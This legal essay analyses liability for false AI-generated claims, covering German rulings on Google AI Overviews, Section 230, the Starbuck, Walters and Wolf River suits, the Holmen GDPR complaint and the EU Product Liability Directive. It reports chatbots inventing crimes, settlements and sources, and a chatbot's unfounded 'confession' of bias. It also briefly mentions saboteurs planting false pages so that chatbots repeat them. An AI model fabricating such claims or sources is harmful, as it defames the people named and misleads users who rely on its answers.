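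Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the overview to a newspaper headline that makes sense by itself. A newspaper's publisher can be liable for such a headline even if the article corrects it. It didn't matter that the text no longer appeared, because Google had given no binding undertaking and its system might produce the text again. Each violation could cost Google up to €250,000. But the court refused to prohibit a claim that the publisher worked with a particular debt collector, because the claim wasn't damaging enough to make Google prove it and the publisher hadn't disproved it.

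The court left open whether Google's duty to check an overview begins only when somebody complains, because the publisher had complained. The law firm Grünecker suggests in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) that this part of the judgment may matter most to search companies, because the court expects them to compare a disputed answer with its sources. That comparison would have revealed the invented connection between the companies, but it wouldn't reveal a falsehood the model had copied accurately from a web page.

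Google said it would appeal, as Connor (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. No court appears to have ruled on an appeal by early December 2026.

### Other German courts

In September 2025, the Frankfurt Regional Court rejected an application by a group of doctors over an AI Overview about penis enlargement. According to the overview, surgeons sever the hidden part of the penis and move it outwards. They actually cut only the ligaments that hold it in place. PPC Land reports that the next lines explained this correctly, so the court found the text as a whole "ultimately not false".

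The doctors had relied on competition law, so they had to show that Google was unreasonably obstructing their business. The court accepted that a false overview could do this in principle. According to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, the court left open whether the overview was Google's own statement. PPC Land's account makes the court seem more sceptical of Google, quoting its doubts about the company's claim that it lacked influence over the output. Both accounts can be right if the court expressed those doubts without deciding the question. The doctors lost because of what an ordinary reader would understand, and the origin of the misleading sentence made no difference.

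Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view of AI search summaries. Grünecker reports that the court declined to treat them as the operator's own commercial communication, because users understand that they summarise other people's websites. The Berlin case concerned trademark and unfair-competition law, so the two decisions don't directly conflict. The Berlin court's reasoning applies much better to a summary that follows its sources than to one that adds a claim they don't contain.

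In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm considered a case in which a chatbot on a clinic's website had falsely described the two doctors who ran the clinic as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that the court held the clinic responsible, and would have done so even if the clinic had given the chatbot only correct information.

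According to the text of the judgment published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the clinic's website had never described those two doctors as specialists, but it had once advertised that some of its employees were. The chatbot may have applied the employees' qualification to their bosses. Under the Hamm ruling, the clinic is responsible whether the chatbot did that or simply guessed. The ruling isn't final, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

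### Section 230 in the United States

American law gives more weight to the difference between repeating a claim and creating one. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a search engine shows a snippet of a forum post about the T2, Tarnwick can sue the person who wrote the post but generally not the search engine. Unlike in Germany, complaining to the search engine usually doesn't change this. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that AOL was immune even though the victim had told it about the false posts.

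The protection doesn't cover information that the service helped to create. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), another appeals court asked whether the service had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. Under that test, a chatbot adds the defamation if it combines two accurate pages into a false accusation, but not if it quotes a defamatory post.

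This table applies that distinction to the T2 story. Only the first row is reasonably settled.

| What the product displays | Who created the false claim | Case for protection |
|---|---|---|
| A snippet quoted from the forum post | The person who wrote the post | Strong |
| An accurate summary of the post | The same person, though the product chose the words | Disputed |
| A rumour the model learned in training | Probably somebody online, but the product may be unable to identify them | Disputed, and harder to argue |
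| A recall inferred from two accurate pages | The product | Weak |
| A guess | The product | Weak |

A company relying on Section 230 has a reason to show that its chatbot got the claim from a web page. Showing that the chatbot stops making the claim when the page is removed would be better evidence than a link to the page.

Some people think Section 230 shouldn't protect generated text at all. During the Supreme Court's hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that an AI system that writes its own content goes beyond choosing or digesting other people's, and so falls outside the protection. The opposing argument, that a model only rearranges what others wrote, is weak for a synthesis error, because nobody else wrote the false part. The Court decided *Gonzalez* without ruling on Section 230, so Gorsuch's remark has no legal force.

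### Starbuck and the chatbot's confession

Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google in Delaware raises the question of what the company knew. Google's products allegedly made 22 false statements about Starbuck between August and October 2025, including that he had a criminal record and had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case on 24 July. Google had sought dismissal with arguments about publication, malice and damages, but had not invoked Section 230.

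Because Starbuck is a public figure, he must eventually prove "actual malice", meaning that the responsible people at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. Part of his case relies on the chatbot's output, which he alleges included admissions of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and of giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users.

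Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a chatbot that, by his own account, constantly produced false statements. Adams replied that a judge can't assume at this stage that everything the chatbot said was false. Delaware requires only that a claim be possible, a lower standard than the one in federal courts. She wrote that it was possible the chatbot could examine its own design and had reported it accurately. Claims Journal (2026) notes that she left the novel questions about AI for later.

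The confession is very weak evidence. Even a model that can sometimes report whether it used a document has no obvious source of information about what executives intended, and it could count users accurately only if it had access to usage records. The figure of 2,843,917 could be tested by asking the same chatbot how many people it had misled about a person who doesn't exist. If it gave another precise number, the original figure would mean little. Google's training data, instructions and internal messages would be far better evidence of deliberate bias, and Starbuck can now seek them in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence.

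Starbuck's letters to Google are probably the stronger part of his case. He sent two to its legal department, on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 statements came later. Adams hadn't seen the letters, so she didn't know which claims they covered. The source of the claims could matter here. The Capitol claim appears on four different dates, which suggests a persistent cause, such as an association in the weights, a web page or a repeated leading question. If the letters mentioned that claim, Google had a chance to find the cause. The claim that Starbuck had shot a man in the leg appears only once. If the claim was a fresh guess, a letter sent two months earlier could hardly have identified it, though Google might have learned from it that more invented claims were likely.

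Starbuck also alleges that the chatbot invented its sources. Adams noted that courts have accepted fabrication as evidence of malice. But invented sources are weaker evidence of what Google's staff knew, because a model can invent a link without anyone at the company knowing, while a journalist who invents a source knows it's false. The case appears to have had no later ruling by early December 2026.

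### Walters and Wolf River

Google relied heavily on *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in OpenAI's favour in May 2025. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued after ChatGPT told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. The journalist had given ChatGPT a link to the complaint. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open links, then described the complaint anyway. The real complaint didn't mention Walters, so the accusation was apparently a guess.

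The Georgia court concluded that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact, because ChatGPT had warned him that it couldn't read the document and he soon established that the answer was false. In distinguishing the case, Adams explained that Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false, whereas Starbuck alleges that he warned Google in advance. The Georgia court also had a full record of the conversation and the warnings, while Adams didn't yet have a comparable record.

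Readers would have more reason to believe a chatbot that had actually opened a page. Search may therefore weaken the defence that succeeded in *Walters*, even if it makes answers more accurate on average.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a more conventional legal claim. According to PPC Land, it noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, and former customers said Google searches had shown them a settlement with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. The government had sued other solar companies but never Wolf River. Mealey's *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025) describes the allegation that Google's product added Wolf River to that real case. If so, this may be another synthesis error. The company alleges that Google cited numerous sources, none of which contained the false claim.

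Wolf River's case is stronger than most for two reasons, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business, Court* (2026). The company appears not to be a public figure, so it probably doesn't have to prove actual malice. It also has evidence of specific losses, including a customer who gave up a $150,000 contract after reading the claims. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

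So far the dispute has been about which court should hear it. Google moved the case to federal court in June 2025, and in January 2026 a judge sent it back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline. No court appears to have ruled on the defamation claim itself by early December 2026.

### The duty of accuracy in EU data protection law

Under Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations must keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or correct any that is inaccurate. Because the regulation protects people, not companies, the Munich court didn't apply it to the publisher, and Tarnwick couldn't use it over the T2 story.

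Fortune (2025) reports that when Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was, the answer falsely stated that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to murder the third. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb (2025) filed a complaint against OpenAI on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority.

OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that had since gained online search. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, noyb agrees that live search has stopped ChatGPT from repeating the story, but suspects that the data behind the story remain in the current models. If noyb is right, the story could return whenever the model answers without searching.

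Whether adding search satisfies the duty of accuracy depends partly on whether a model's weights contain personal data. In 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that language models don't store personal data as such, which would make the output the main concern. Later that year, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. If the weights contain Holmen's personal data, that data remains inaccurate after search is added. If they don't, OpenAI could argue that it has already met the duty by correcting the output.

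It isn't clear that the weights ever contained this story. The Decoder couldn't reproduce the answer with ChatGPT or four other chatbots, and it didn't have the full chat history, so it couldn't rule out that earlier prompts had influenced the answer. noyb said that memory was off and that the answer could be reproduced from other accounts, but hadn't published evidence of this. If the original version of the model, with search off, also invented crimes for a made-up Norwegian name, its answer about Holmen was probably a guess, and there might be no stored falsehood about him to erase.

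The source of the claim matters for the remedy. The complaint asks the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to eliminate inaccurate results, according to noyb's case page. Fine-tuning on facts about Holmen might correct a stored association, but it wouldn't protect other little-known Norwegians from a model that guesses. In an earlier case about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could block certain prompts but couldn't correct the data. The Irish regulator now leads the Holmen case, which was still pending about 20 months after noyb filed it.

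### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it explicitly includes software. Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt.

The directive won't help Tarnwick. Only people can claim compensation, and only for certain kinds of damage:

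- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health
- damage to property, other than the defective product and property used only for work
- loss or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for work

The list doesn't include reputational harm or lost business. Someone in Holmen's position could at most claim for a recognised psychological injury, and would still have to show that a defective product caused it. National defamation law still applies separately.

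The directive might apply if a chatbot told a customer that a kettle was safe to run dry, and the kettle then set fire to the kitchen. But the directive's recitals exclude information as such from the definition of a product. In *VI v Krone* (2021), a case under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing dangerous advice didn't make a newspaper a defective product. The newspaper's column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot's maker could argue that a false answer is also just information. The customer could reply that the software's function is to produce answers, so it is defective if they are dangerous. The customer's argument seems to fit a system that generates its advice better than one that displays somebody else's text, but courts will have to decide.

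The source of the false advice would matter less to the customer than to the companies involved. A manufacturer's liability to the injured person doesn't shrink because a third party also contributed to the damage. If a saboteur had planted the advice on a web page and the chatbot was defective in trusting it, the manufacturer would have to compensate the customer in full and could then try to recover money from the saboteur.

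The rules on evidence could be the most useful part. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. An injured customer might therefore need only the original conversation and a comparison of the model's answers with search on and off to obtain logs and training records that no outsider could otherwise see.

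### Dividing the fault

Several parties can be at fault for the same false claim, and each tends to hold different evidence. The following evidence would help, in addition to the records that the person who got the answer should save.

| Party | How it might be at fault | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | It trained on material it knew to be false, or ignored complaints about a recurring claim | Training data, filter settings, checkpoints and the complaint file |
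| Deployer | It fine-tuned on bad documents, put the claim in its instructions, or left a faulty chatbot running after a complaint | Fine-tuning data, old versions of the instructions, prompt and search logs |
| Website | It published the claim carelessly, or kept it online after learning that it was false | Archived copies, edit history and the complaint |
| Saboteur | They invented the claim and spread it so that chatbots would repeat it | Drafts, payments, account records and publication dates |
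| User | They led the chatbot into the claim and then presented it as the chatbot's own | The complete conversation, including earlier prompts and saved notes |

The deployer is often the easiest party to sue because it put the chatbot in front of the customer. Air Canada and the clinic in Hamm were both sued as deployers. A deployer may then try to recover its losses from the developer, but it needs to know where the false claim came from, since a developer won't want to pay for a claim that the deployer's own documents supplied. With a product such as Google's AI Overviews, one company is the developer, deployer and search engine operator, so the victim doesn't have to separate these roles.

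American defamation law can hold the author of a false statement responsible for harm from its repetition if the repetition was reasonably to be expected. A saboteur who publishes a false story so that chatbots will repeat it expects that repetition, and so may be liable even if most of the harm comes from chatbots' answers rather than the original page. It is harder to prove that a particular page caused a particular answer, especially if the model learned the story in training, because the victim would then need the developer's records.

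If the T2 story is both in the weights and on a retrieved page, the claim is over-determined, and the developer and the website can each argue that the chatbot would have repeated it without them. Minnesota's Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), where a fire started by a railway engine merged with another fire and burned the plaintiff's property. The court held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a material element in the damage, even if the other fire would have done the same damage. By analogy, the website couldn't avoid liability merely because the model had also learned the story in training, but Tarnwick would still have to show that the page played a material part.
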